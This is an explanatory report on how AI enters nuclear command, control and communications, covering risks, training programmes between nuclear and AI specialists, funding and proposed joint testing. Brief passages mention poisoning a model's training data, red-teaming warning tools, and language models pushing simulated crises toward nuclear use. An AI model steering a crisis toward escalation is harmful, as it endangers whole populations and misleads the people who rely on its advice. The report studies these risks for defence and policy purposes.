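# How governments, militaries, researchers and AI companies cooperate on AI and nuclear stability

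## The risks, and what each group knows and controls

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each relies on a system of people, sensors, communication links and procedures to warn of an attack and carry orders to its nuclear forces. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to become part of these systems. It also gives adversaries better tools to spy on the systems, break into them or deceive the people who run them. AI-cyber-nuclear risk is the danger that AI, or cyber operations that use or target AI, will make the use of nuclear weapons more likely.

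Private companies build most of the advanced AI, while states control nuclear arsenals, doctrine and secrets. A government can therefore know exactly how its warning system works but have little idea how a language model fails, and the reverse is true of a company. Efforts to close this gap include joint training, model testing, contracts, incident reports, diplomacy and states' reviews of their own nuclear systems. All of them depend on some understanding of what could go wrong and who could notice it.

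### Strategic stability and the command system

Analysts judge the danger by its effect on strategic stability. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) and to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability). Improving one can weaken the other. A state that adds missiles so that some would survive an attack has less reason to fire early in a crisis, but it gives its rival a reason to build up its own force.

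Warnings and orders pass through nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The United States uses over 250 NC3 programmes to control more than 3,700 nuclear weapons, according to *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. Specialists call the mission "always/never" because the weapons must always be available to a president who orders their use and must never go off without that order. NC3 has five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, force management (keeping weapons and crews ready) and force direction (sending the orders). Other states define NC3 differently. In China, SIPRI notes, the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems, so two governments could make the same promise about "NC3" and mean different things.

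The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 shows how a warning can lead to a launch decision. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had overnight command of Serpukhov-15, the secret bunker where Soviet officers watched for a nuclear strike, and was responsible for alerting his superiors (Sweeney 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). Oko, a partly automated satellite warning system, reported one incoming US missile and then four more. If Petrov had passed the warning up as genuine, a preliminary command could have followed. According to Chatham House, that command would have unlocked the chain of control and made it ready for a launch order from the leadership.

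Petrov judged the alarm false because he expected the United States to open a war with a barrage, not five missiles, and because he distrusted the satellites. Ground radar, which was more reliable and would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. A satellite had detected sunlight reflected off clouds, which set off the alarm. Accounts differ on what Petrov told his superiors. Chatham House says he reported a false alarm, while the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, says he broke procedure by not informing them at all.

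Either way, the chain stopped at Petrov, the duty officer, because he had reasons for doubt that did not come from the machine. AI could strengthen such reasons, for instance by checking one sensor against another, but it could also weaken them. Petrov knew that Soviet warning systems were patchy, whereas an officer whose system has been right for years and presents its findings fluently has less reason to doubt it.

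### Eight uses of AI in a nuclear enterprise

"AI in nuclear weapons" covers very different uses. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, brought together more than 60 people from government, research, industry and philanthropy. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) sorts the uses they discussed into eight groups.

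The participants were clearest about the two ends of the scale. They judged that research and development might be less risky and that decision support could be extremely risky. Most of the other ratings below come from Austin Long's background paper for the meeting. Long, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was formerly deputy director for strategic stability on the US Joint Staff.

| Use | What AI would do | How risky |
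|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Automate parts of weapons research with plentiful data, such as simulations of explosions, ageing and safety | Less risky (participants) |
| Situation monitoring | Combine data from many sensors, including early warning of launches | Mixed: may add accidental errors to warning, may improve analysis (participants) |
| Decision-making | Support leaders' conferences and advise the president or commanders | Potentially extreme (participants) |
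| Planning | Draft and check operational plans and targeting | Less risky (Long); higher risk (the Federation's 2025 workshop) |
| Communications | Route messages and rebuild pathways when links fail | Lower end (Long) |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Monitor equipment and predict failures | Modest or negligible (Long) |
| Force management | Help with training, logistics, force planning and deployments | Modest or negligible (Long) |
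| Force direction | Anything from sturdier links for orders to fully automated launch | Depends on the version; automated launch is the extreme (participants and Long) |

Long and the participants in the 2025 workshop disagree about planning, but they were considering different uses of AI. Long was thinking of the machine-learning tools that already do much of the first sorting of US satellite images, which are then used in targeting. He thinks they may prevent mistakes like the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The workshop participants were thinking of war plans built on estimates of an adversary's capabilities and threats, where reliable data are scarce. Both can be right, because an analyst can't check a forecast of what an enemy will do the way they can check a building against a photograph.

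Decision aids show how a safe use of AI can gradually become a dangerous one. A US president already has a binder of reference material, known as the Black Book, to help with decisions. Long imagines the same pages on a tablet, then with links to databases, then with software that predicts what the president is trying to ask, and finally with recommended courses of action. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but he thinks each probably makes the tool riskier. The Soviet Union went beyond advice and partly automated launch. Its leaders had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers with delegated authority, so they built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that could enable a launch without further action by the leadership once certain conditions held. Long worries that a leader with the same fears today might find AI attractive for the same reason.

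### Four routes from AI to nuclear danger

An AI error in warning or advice would reach a leader in the way the 1983 false alarm could have. A model classifies a harmless event as an attack, or misses a real one, when it processes sensor data. An operator with little time accepts the output, and a leader picks from a short list of prepared options. No large-scale nuclear attack has ever happened, so developers would need synthetic data, meaning artificial records of events that never took place, and AI systems often struggle when real conditions differ from their training. Even experts often cannot say why a model produced a given output. People also tend to trust a machine over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US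 non-profit, reports one expert's concern that a language model can instantly produce a polished briefing for the president, and that the polish suggests subordinates have already thought hard about it. SIPRI notes that researchers have also seen language models push simulated crises towards nuclear use.

Time pressure makes all of these risks worse. A panellist at the 2026 meeting argued that delay is useful in itself, because human channels such as diplomacy slow a crisis down. In May 2025 India struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres with BrahMos cruise missiles. According to SIPRI, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Advocates of AI hope that faster processing will leave more time for such assessments. Some participants in the 2025 workshop feared that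 faster analysis would instead lead to faster decisions and speed up the conflict. The danger is greatest under a launch-on-warning posture, in which a state fires on the warning alone, before the attacking warheads land.

Long responds that AI should be compared with the present warning system, not with a perfect one. US warning is already highly automated, and he expects the risk of an AI false alarm to be modest compared with today's risk. Outsiders cannot determine whether he is right because there are no public error rates for either system. His argument is sound as long as people still check AI warnings as they check warnings now, but it is much weaker if commanders treat the new system's accuracy as a reason to drop one of those checks.

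A cyber attack that starts outside the nuclear system could still reach it. An intruder could use AI to find and exploit a flaw in a network faster than the defenders can repair it. If the network serves both conventional and nuclear forces, even a spy with no interest in nuclear weapons may end up inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Defenders who discover the intrusion may be unable to tell whether it was meant to read messages or to block a retaliatory order. A government that fears its orders will be blocked has a reason to act while they still get through. In a dialogue described by SIPRI, Chinese and US experts identified both espionage against NC3 and attacks on shared systems as dangers, and added that a third party might stage an intrusion to provoke a war.

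Putting AI inside NC3 would give attackers another way to interfere with it, because corrupting a model's training data ("data poisoning") can skew its output without access to a missile. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review also kept open a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", which SIPRI takes to include cyber attacks. Military planners call operations against missiles before they fly "left of launch". In The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, Daniel Boguslaw argues that AI is increasingly entering the systems that predict a launch and choose what to disable. Whether or not his alarm is warranted, a state that expects sabotage to disarm it has a reason to fire sooner.

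An attacker can use fabricated evidence to influence a nuclear decision without access to any nuclear system. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, which makes the president's information a target. Several experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues feared "good decisions based on bad information". The interviewees sketched a possible operation in which the attacker plants false facts and a faked recording of a trusted person across several unsecured channels, and perhaps blinds selected sensors at the same time, so that the false information seems to be independently confirmed. The aim might be to provoke a mistaken retaliation, or to make the president doubt a true report of attack or the readiness and loyalty of the forces.

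AI can also help attackers target the people who operate nuclear forces. It can identify them from the traces left by their phones and apps, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls "digital exhaust", and tailor deceptive messages to each person. One interviewee described a campaign, planned over years, that would cut a state's ability to retaliate by 10 per cent or more when the attacker triggered it. Advertisers and political operatives already use these targeting methods, but their use against nuclear forces is conjecture. Leaders could also check a forged video against information from radar, satellites and secure lines. Such a video would probably matter most in the days before any launch, when leaders are guessing at intentions, which sensors can't detect. Requiring a human in the loop gives little protection against this kind of deception because it targets that human.

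The risk from AI that finds hidden forces develops more slowly, and it affects what states buy as much as how they act in a crisis. Deterrence depends on the ability to strike second. An attacker holds back because enough submarines and mobile launchers would survive to retaliate, and they survive largely by hiding. Shaw and colleagues recount how a team under the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis used a North Korean propaganda video from 2013 to find what appeared to be the country's most important assembly plant for missile launchers. The team modelled the building in the background with free software and matched its windows to satellite images. This took rare human skill, but software may come to do parts of it continuously and over whole countries.

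A state that expects this can build more missiles, move them about, adopt launch on warning, or plan to use them before it loses them. Building more missiles damages arms race stability, especially since New START expired, while launch on warning and plans for early use damage crisis stability. The belief alone can prompt these responses, whether or not the sensors work. SIPRI cites a May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, that argues for a mobile land-based missile on the grounds that AI and better sensors threaten missile submarines. It also cites work from Tsinghua University on Chinese and Russian fears for their mobile launchers. A counter-argument, raised about China at the 2025 workshop, is that the side that hides can also use AI to track and avoid the searchers. Nobody can yet say which side gains more, and military planners tend to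 assume the worst when they are unsure.

### What AI could improve

Shaw and colleagues drew on 32 interviews with specialists in nuclear security and technology, and grouped the answers under three risks and three opportunities, without claiming a consensus. The risks are new weaknesses in nuclear forces, new paths to nuclear use, and easier proliferation and terrorism. The third risk is more about who acquires nuclear weapons than about how existing arsenals are managed or used. The opportunities are greater confidence in warning systems, stronger deterrence with less pressure for an arms race, and help with arms control, non-proliferation and threat reduction.

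Better warning is most directly relevant to the 1983 false alarm. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman, a US defence contractor, was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by weighing an object's speed, shape and altitude. A system could also look for odd readings that point to a broken sensor, or compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles to catch the kind of mistake Oko made. Shaw and colleagues propose a "multi-model rule", in which several distinct models vote on whether an attack is under way. The rule is sensible, but its value depends on the models failing independently. Models trained on the same synthetic attacks may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would be no better evidence of an attack than Oko's five reports were.

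For deterrence, the interviewees proposed better protection for people and communication networks that are harder to disable. Shirley Ann Jackson, a former university president, suggested planting invented personnel in commercial data stores as decoys, which would help expose an attack on, for example, missile launch officers. For arms control, the interviewees suggested cheaper sensors and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let one side show that its weapons are where it declared them to be without revealing their exact location.

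The firmest evidence comes from non-proliferation. In 2019 and 2020, NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies applied machine learning to public trade data. The method found twice as many potentially high-risk traders as earlier manual work had, and produced 50 new leads from more than four million records. Analysts then had to review those leads. This is roughly the arrangement that the 2025 workshop considered safest, with real data, a clear measure of success and time for a person to check. Arms control involves a harder trade-off, because a sensor network that lets an inspector count launchers can also let an attacker find them.

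### Actual use in 2026

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop agreed that the United States already uses AI in early warning and signals processing. In tactical early warning, it uses "classic" AI, which follows rules written by programmers, to merge data from several command centres. The participants thought the military was probably exploring machine learning, but could not tell from public sources whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. They knew of no US guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3. Much of the system was too old to run modern AI, which left some time to write such guidance.

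The public record since then consists mostly of statements of intent. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* covers a 2026 speech in which Admiral Richard Correll, head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, described AI integration and NC3 modernisation as parts of a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and pick out threats. However, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written on AI and nuclear stability since 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity continued. These accounts are compatible if the military is funding tools at the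 edge of the nuclear system and leaving its core for later.

Other states disclose less. The commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces has said it is "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons, because his service has not fully studied the AI it is introducing even for routine tasks. SIPRI finds no public evidence directly linking AI to China's new early-warning network. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, until recently the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, called the integration of AI into each country's military "a well-kept secret".

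Secrecy leaves room for people to misread even the public commitments. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Many people took this as a ban on AI in NC3. Chris McGuire, who worked on the policy in the White House, told ChinaTalk that this reading is "profoundly wrong". He expects AI throughout NC3, with the decision itself reserved for the president. Early warning also informs that decision, so the commitment requires a human somewhere in the warning chain too, but it doesn't specify how much that person must be able to see, question or overrule.

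### Why the Manhattan Project is a poor model

Several participants in the 2026 meeting objected to using the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a model for handling AI, as people in Washington often do, the Federation of American Scientists reports. In the 1940s the US government led the research, paid for it and imposed the safeguards. Today it is not the main builder of advanced AI, so it cannot manage the problem by centralised secrecy or direct command. Investment in AI data centres, driven mostly by commercial demand, has passed $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project. The same shift from government to private companies has taken place around the nuclear system. Governments operated fewer than 500 satellites in the 1990s, while SpaceX alone had more than 8,000 in orbit by late 2025, according to Shaw and colleagues.

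In another background paper for the meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace attributes the difference to what a state can count. Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a bomb, and inspectors can say roughly how much of either is significant. Computing power has no such threshold, because data, training methods and design also determine what a model can do. Private firms also make and distribute the hardware. Panda points out that secrecy was never enough to control the bomb, because other countries could learn the physics, as its makers knew before the first test.

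The analogy still fits the nuclear half of the subject, because warheads, test data and launch procedures remain state monopolies. A company cannot buy or deduce what it would need to know about them. The wartime project put its scientists and its secrets under one authority, but that knowledge is now divided between governments and companies. Participants in the 2026 meeting said that officials do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules, and that developers do not understand nuclear operations well enough to foresee how their products would behave in them. The state can no longer simply direct the developers, so it has to regulate them, buy from them or persuade them. Strategic Command's planned NC3 Innovation Alliance is one attempt to do this, inviting businesses and universities into a joint research agreement, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation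 Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*.

| Group | What it knows | What it controls | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Nuclear doctrine, intelligence on adversaries, what they would accept in negotiations | Launch authority, classification of secrets, budgets, law, treaties | A detailed grasp of what current models can do; direct control over their development |
| Defence communities (armed forces, ministries, weapons laboratories and their contractors) | How NC3 works and fails, crew routines, data from past nuclear tests | The nuclear systems themselves, and the requirements for anything added to them | Modern computing in much of US NC3; proven ways to evaluate advanced models for nuclear uses |
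| Academia and think tanks | The history of crises, deterrence theory, research on how people rely on machines, analysis of open sources | Their own research and publications; unofficial meetings, including with foreign experts | Most classified facts; authority to change any system |
| Companies | How their models work, how they trained them and where they break | The models and the terms of access; many commercial satellites and large stores of personal data | Knowledge of nuclear operations and crisis decisions, and access to most of the secrets that would supply it |

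## Teaching nuclear and AI specialists each other's work

Officials who write rules for AI in nuclear systems and the developers who follow them need to understand each requirement in the same way. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, ran an exercise in which AI researchers and policymakers used "explainability" to mean different things. The researchers meant technical methods, some of them built into a model, that help people follow how it produces its output, while the policymakers meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its conclusion. A contractor could therefore meet a written requirement for "explainable" warning software by supplying the technical methods, yet give the duty officer nothing he could use in the ten minutes available.

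Developers, in turn, need to learn how staff in a warning centre would use a model, because otherwise they cannot say whether it is safe enough to put there. One technical expert in the exercise pointed out that the same algorithm can be defensible or dangerous depending on how staff use it. Staff who use it to generate hypotheses must check any attack it suggests, whereas staff who use it to verify hypotheses treat its output as the check.

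Nuclear staff have also had little reason to learn about AI. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that people in his field tend to ask why they should take up AI when they have so many other problems, such as working out how many more weapons the United States needs.

### The roundtable of February 2026

Experts sorted the eight nuclear uses of AI at a meeting in Washington on 10 February 2026. The Future of Life Institute paid for the meeting and organised it with the Federation of American Scientists. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Donald Bacon, a Republican, joined the specialists to give the view from Congress. Several speakers described the specialists' ignorance of each other's fields as a translation problem between communities that "do not yet share language, assumptions, or incentives".

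Those three differences need different remedies. A glossary can help a good deal with language, and regular contact can correct assumptions. Incentives are harder to change. A course will not alter the fact that a developer who sells one general product to millions of customers gains little from studying a customer with very unusual needs.

The participants complained that debate stalls when people treat "AI" as a single thing. They wanted every discussion to name the system, the nuclear function it would affect and the control that people would keep. Ankit Panda's background paper discusses the Personnel Reliability Program, which the United States uses to vet staff with nuclear duties. Panda thinks the programme will have to expand as AI spreads into command systems, partly because some people's behaviour reportedly changed after they used AI systems.

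The Federation published its account in March 2026, with five policy options for Congress, the executive branch and companies. One was to create standing channels for officials, developers, weapons laboratories and military operators to brief one another. Others covered testing and layered governance. The Federation stated that no individual participant had endorsed the options. It attributed remarks to "several speakers" or "a panelist", so readers cannot tell whether developers admitted knowing little about nuclear operations or nuclear specialists said this about them. The diagnosis is still credible because Wehsener and colleagues had seen the same confusion three years earlier.

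### From a State Department study to a training course

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit, has worked on this gap for longer. According to its *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, IST began working on AI and national security in 2017, started a joint project with a centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2018, and held a discussion on modernising NC3 with the Nautilus Institute and a Stanford University project in January 2019. Later that year it published papers on the command systems of all nine nuclear-armed states.

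IST published the study by Wehsener and colleagues in February 2023. The State Department's arms control bureau sponsored it, and Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, helped with the research. Senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office took part, along with AI researchers who mostly worked on safety. After roundtables and workshops on both coasts, the participants played a tabletop exercise as national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. The organisers added AI in steps. The players first decided whether to adopt it, then saw a rival match them. Next they merged their data into one stream and fed it into a tool that advised leaders. They then suffered attacks on that tool, and finally let it help choose targets.

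The AI researchers asked whether systems like these could exist, while the policymakers distrusted them because they found them hard to understand and could not tell a realistic system from an unrealistic one. Players had more confidence in human advisers than in machines. They fairly readily accepted a tool for reducing casualties but argued over another that estimated the risk of escalation. Some were willing to leave the AI running in a crisis to see how accurate it was, but not to act on its output.

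This is the reverse of automation bias, and it has its own danger, because people who distrust everything they do not understand will also distrust a correct warning. The players also knew that the game was about the dangers of AI, and Wehsener and colleagues did not measure the size of the gap in confidence. They wondered whether familiarity would close it. If so, training has a drawback as well as a benefit, since it could remove a crude form of caution before anyone has shown that the systems deserve more trust.

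The study went to its government sponsor and the public. It proposed four kinds of confidence-building measure: promises to limit AI in certain weapons, shared standards, education for policymakers and diplomats, and better lines of communication. It left open whether officials should learn about AI themselves or just have access to experts.

The next large meeting held by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), on 10 April 2025, brought together sixty experts and officials. Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with global catastrophic risks, paid for it. IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) lists among the participants Todd Sriver, who directs nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in the Pentagon's acquisition office, and Colonel Steven Wyatt, head of the Air Force's NC3 division. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command,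 and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio gave opening remarks. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir also took part, in what was probably one of the few unclassified meetings to bring people who make AI models into such close contact with people who buy nuclear command systems.

To keep secrets out of the discussion, the organisers used fiction. They varied how far states had put AI into NC3 and what rules they had agreed, and described four possible worlds, which appear in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025):

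- In the "AI Stability Zone", states use a great deal of AI under strict rules, one of which forbids it to change or recommend target lists.
- In the "AI Arms Race", they use it just as widely with no agreed controls.
- Under "Human-Controlled Stability", they confine it to support work such as logistics and maintenance.
- Under "Asymmetric Instability", the United States and China hold back while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea do not.

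Each group listed eight to ten decisions or events that would have to happen by 2030 for its world to come about, then worked through the effects on warning, targeting and advice to leaders. In both of the stable worlds, the groups imagined states restraining themselves only after AI errors had brought them close to disaster. Training is meant to teach the same lesson without the near miss. However, the command systems in the exercise were invented, so a developer who spends a day working with them still does not know how the real ones work.

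The workshop led to two publications, the scenarios and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), a primer on what counts as new AI in a field that has used automation for decades. Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, also concluded that military purchasing is too slow for the technology, and that NC3 operators do not want powerful new tools because they doubt the quality of the data. Neither comes simply from a lack of knowledge, and the operators may be right.

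Longview then paid for a second phase. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) set out plans for an executive committee and four working groups, on competition in AI, views from around the world, technical trends, and norms and governance. IST's intended readers were the Pentagon, Strategic Command, the National Security Council, the governments of nuclear-armed states and companies that build AI. It wanted purpose-built war games, and said that no existing framework could credibly certify AI for military systems, let alone for NC3. Its staff discussed early findings at Strategic Command's Deterrence Symposium in the summer of 2026, according to Cortino's *IST at STRATCOM* (2026).

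The most direct attempt is the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator, which the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced on the day of the Washington roundtable. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, gave $400,000. IST's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) describes a programme that runs from March to December. Participants typically have at least seven to ten years' experience and keep their jobs throughout. They spend five days in the Bay Area with AI practitioners, who show them working systems and ways to evaluate those systems. They also attend monthly online seminars and work in small groups on tools or frameworks for policymakers. Mishra's *On the Ground in Silicon Valley* (2026) recounts the Bay Area week, which took place in July.

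The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists the 26 members and their employers. The institute chose them from over 100 applicants. Eight work for the US armed forces and Defense Department, six for civilian departments, and six for weapons laboratories, a weapons plant and a federally funded research centre. Two work for NATO and the United Nations, and four for universities, non-profits or a grant-maker. Their jobs include evaluating missile crews, building decision-support tools for the modernisation of US nuclear forces, and running the secure lines between the State Department and foreign governments.

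None of the 26 works for an AI developer, so the Accelerator addresses only half of the gap, nuclear specialists' need to learn about AI. *Two Black Boxes* (Murphy, 2026), written for IST after the July week, calls for literacy that both groups share. But while a nuclear officer can learn a lot about AI from a public model and a willing engineer, an engineer needs a security clearance to see how a warning centre works.

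### Participants outside the United States

The Accelerator's members are nationals of six countries, but none works for a non-U.S. government. IST accepted foreign applicants and, in the first year, gave preference to people from the United States and its allies and partners. The NATO and UN staff may pass some of the teaching on to European ministries and disarmament diplomats.

European institutes took up the subject early, mainly through research. Wehsener and colleagues drew on a 2019 SIPRI volume about Euro-Atlantic views of AI and nuclear risk, and on a 2021 study of deep learning in early warning from BASIC, a London think tank. Officials can usefully read such work, but it does not give them the experience of using a model and seeing it fail.

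China has tried to bridge the divide between companies and the military through "civil-military fusion", a state policy of directing commercial technology to military use. Wehsener and colleagues describe growing ties between leading Chinese firms, research universities and units such as the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, but they consider the policy's success debatable. Closer ties could give Chinese engineers a better idea of what the military needs, but would not necessarily make anyone more candid about errors. When the study appeared, both Beijing and Moscow had largely avoided talks on how new technologies might affect nuclear deterrence. A course for Americans and their allies cannot teach Chinese officers what American officers mean by human control.

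### Evidence of an effect

In its accounts of the programme, IST lists meetings, participants and publications, but does not claim that they led a government to rewrite a rule or a company to redesign a product. The closest match between a recommendation and a later policy is the understanding between the United States and China that AI should not decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The 2023 study had recommended promises of that general kind, but the United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

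An older case gives an idea of what proof would look like, because anyone can compare a task force's report with the law that followed. *How America Lost Its Most Important Defense Tech Habit* (Barry, 2026) describes a 1976 Pentagon task force chaired by J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments. Its report advised the government to control the export of militarily critical technologies instead of finished products, and Congress put much of that advice into the Export Administration Act of 1979. Barry thinks the task force succeeded because a senior executive told the Pentagon, in public, what an adversary could do with his industry's products.

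IST has mostly done the opposite. It ran its 2023 study under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and it based its 2025 workshop on imaginary worlds. People probably spoke more freely as a result, but Congress cannot act on an anonymous warning. Bucy also had an official client, the Defense Science Board, whereas a Pentagon official can ignore a think tank's paper without giving a reason.

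This evidence is not enough to call the programme a failure. Bucy's ideas took three years to become law, and the Accelerator does not finish until December 2026. If Sriver or Wyatt changed a requirement after the 2025 workshop, the change might well be secret, so the lack of public news does not show whether either of them did.

Publications by members are weak evidence too. Rebecca Davis Gibbons of the University of Maine System belongs to the Accelerator's first cohort. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, September 2026) compares the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of a few company heads to release AI models that others could misuse on a large scale. The programme is meant to encourage this sort of argument across the two fields, but IST selects people with a record in nuclear policy, and she might have written it anyway.

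IST could find out more without using secret information. It could set members a practical task before and after the course, such as finding the flaws in a draft requirement for AI warning software. It could give the same task to applicants who narrowly missed a place, who would make a reasonable comparison group. A year later, it could ask both groups whether they had written or blocked a requirement for an AI system.

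### Dependence on a few foundations

Apart from the State Department's support for the 2023 study, philanthropy paid for all the main activities described here, and some people appear repeatedly. In 2025 Carnegie Corporation, Longview, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge formed a consortium to spend $10.2 million over two years on nuclear risk, including its overlap with AI and space. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* quotes James McKeon of Carnegie and Carl Robichaud of Longview on why it was formed. McKeon also spoke for Carnegie when IST launched the Accelerator, and IST has thanked Robichaud for supporting its work on NC3. Maximilian Hoell, one of the Accelerator's 26 members, works for Longview, which funds IST.

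The funders argue that the field needs people who understand both the technology and the politics, and that developing this expertise takes long-term investment. Robichaud hoped the consortium would bring in a new wave of experts. Foundation money also lets a think tank bring the Pentagon and OpenAI together without working for either. Other funders have their own interests. Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which sells AI, has supported research on AI in cybersecurity at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), according to the institute's *IST's Efforts in an Age of AI* (2024). Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, gives some of the history of government money by discussing a book by the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson about Cold War experts who advised the government, campaigned for arms control in public and worked for weapons-makers in private.

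One objection to this funding is that a handful of programme officers can shape what a small field studies. The consortium's members decide who gets the money, and they expected to give at least $500,000 at a time, so the first $10.2 million would cover about twenty grants at most. Grants that size suit an established institute better than a critic working alone. Researchers whose next grant will probably come from the same four donors also have a reason not to tell them that a programme achieved nothing. None of this shows that a funder has altered a finding, and the Federation of American Scientists states that its roundtable report does not necessarily reflect its funder's views. Still, an evaluation by someone who does not expect a grant from these donors would be more convincing than any such disclaimer.

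The sums are also tiny. The United States expects to spend nearly $1 trillion over a decade on operating and modernising its nuclear forces, or roughly 20,000 times what the consortium planned to spend each year. The Accelerator costs about $15,000 per member, and 20 of the 26 members work for the US government or for laboratories and research centres that it funds. A foundation now pays to teach these public servants part of their job, so the training will last only as long as the foundation remains interested. The government could easily afford to pay instead, and it would then have a reason to ask what its staff had learned.

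## Testing AI for nuclear-related uses

Finding out whether an AI warning tool works requires structured trials of the tool in a stated use, which specialists call testing and evaluation. A week with AI engineers will help an officer ask better questions about the tool, but it can't replace these trials. Participants in the 2026 Washington roundtable doubted that conventional software testing would be enough. They called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks, unexpectedly poor at others and sensitive to context, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence of how a model will perform in another. The Federation of American Scientists listed a testing regime made specifically for nuclear uses among its policy options.

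No single group could run it, because the company has the model while the armed forces have the sensor records and the crews.

### Six steps of a joint test

No government has published a full procedure for testing AI in a nuclear role, but existing proposals imply six steps. To illustrate them, suppose a company offers a tool that merges satellite and radar data and alerts a duty crew when missiles seem to be approaching.

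| Step | What the testers do | Who supplies what |
|---|---|---|
| Define the function | Write down what the tool does, what it must never do and what the crew still decides | The military command states the task; the developer states the model's known limits |
| Choose data and scenarios | Assemble recorded sensor data and simulated attacks that the developer has never seen | The armed forces supply the records, weapons laboratories the simulations, historians the past false alarms |
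| Attack the system | Try to corrupt, deceive or hijack the tool | Government and outside red teams supply the attackers; the developer opens up the model and its training records |
| Test people and AI together | Run the tool with real crews under realistic strain | The armed forces supply the crews; academic psychologists design the experiment |
| Set a pass mark | Fix the acceptable rates of missed attacks and false alarms before seeing the results | Political leaders choose the numbers; statisticians say which ones a test could confirm |
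| Retest after every change | Repeat the trials when the model, the data or the use changes | The developer reports each change; the government decides whether the tool stays in service |

Testing an AI tool for nuclear-related use requires a precise definition of what the tool will do. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes one nuclear function, situation monitoring, as collecting, maintaining, assessing and disseminating information. A tool that only collects readings needs a different test from one that assesses them. The definition should also name the alternative to the tool. After its 2025 workshop, the Federation of American Scientists recommended that governments compare any AI proposal with simpler equipment or a change of doctrine, since there are other ways to give a leader more time. The existing crew and equipment should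 therefore go through the same trials as the new tool. That comparison is needed to settle Austin Long's argument that AI warning may be no worse than the existing US warning system.

Testers can measure an AI tool's false alarms on real data, because armed forces have years of recordings from days on which nobody attacked. To measure missed attacks, they have to simulate the attacks, and a tool can score perfectly on simulated launches by learning the quirks of the simulator. One partial remedy is to have the test attacks built by a second laboratory that works separately from the one that supplied the training data. For tools that write text, testers also have to measure confabulation, the confident invention of false statements. Public tests for this exist, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a memo by a policy fellow, argues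 that the test data must resemble the actual use. Some of those data would be secret, so the developer's engineers may need clearances to see why their model failed.

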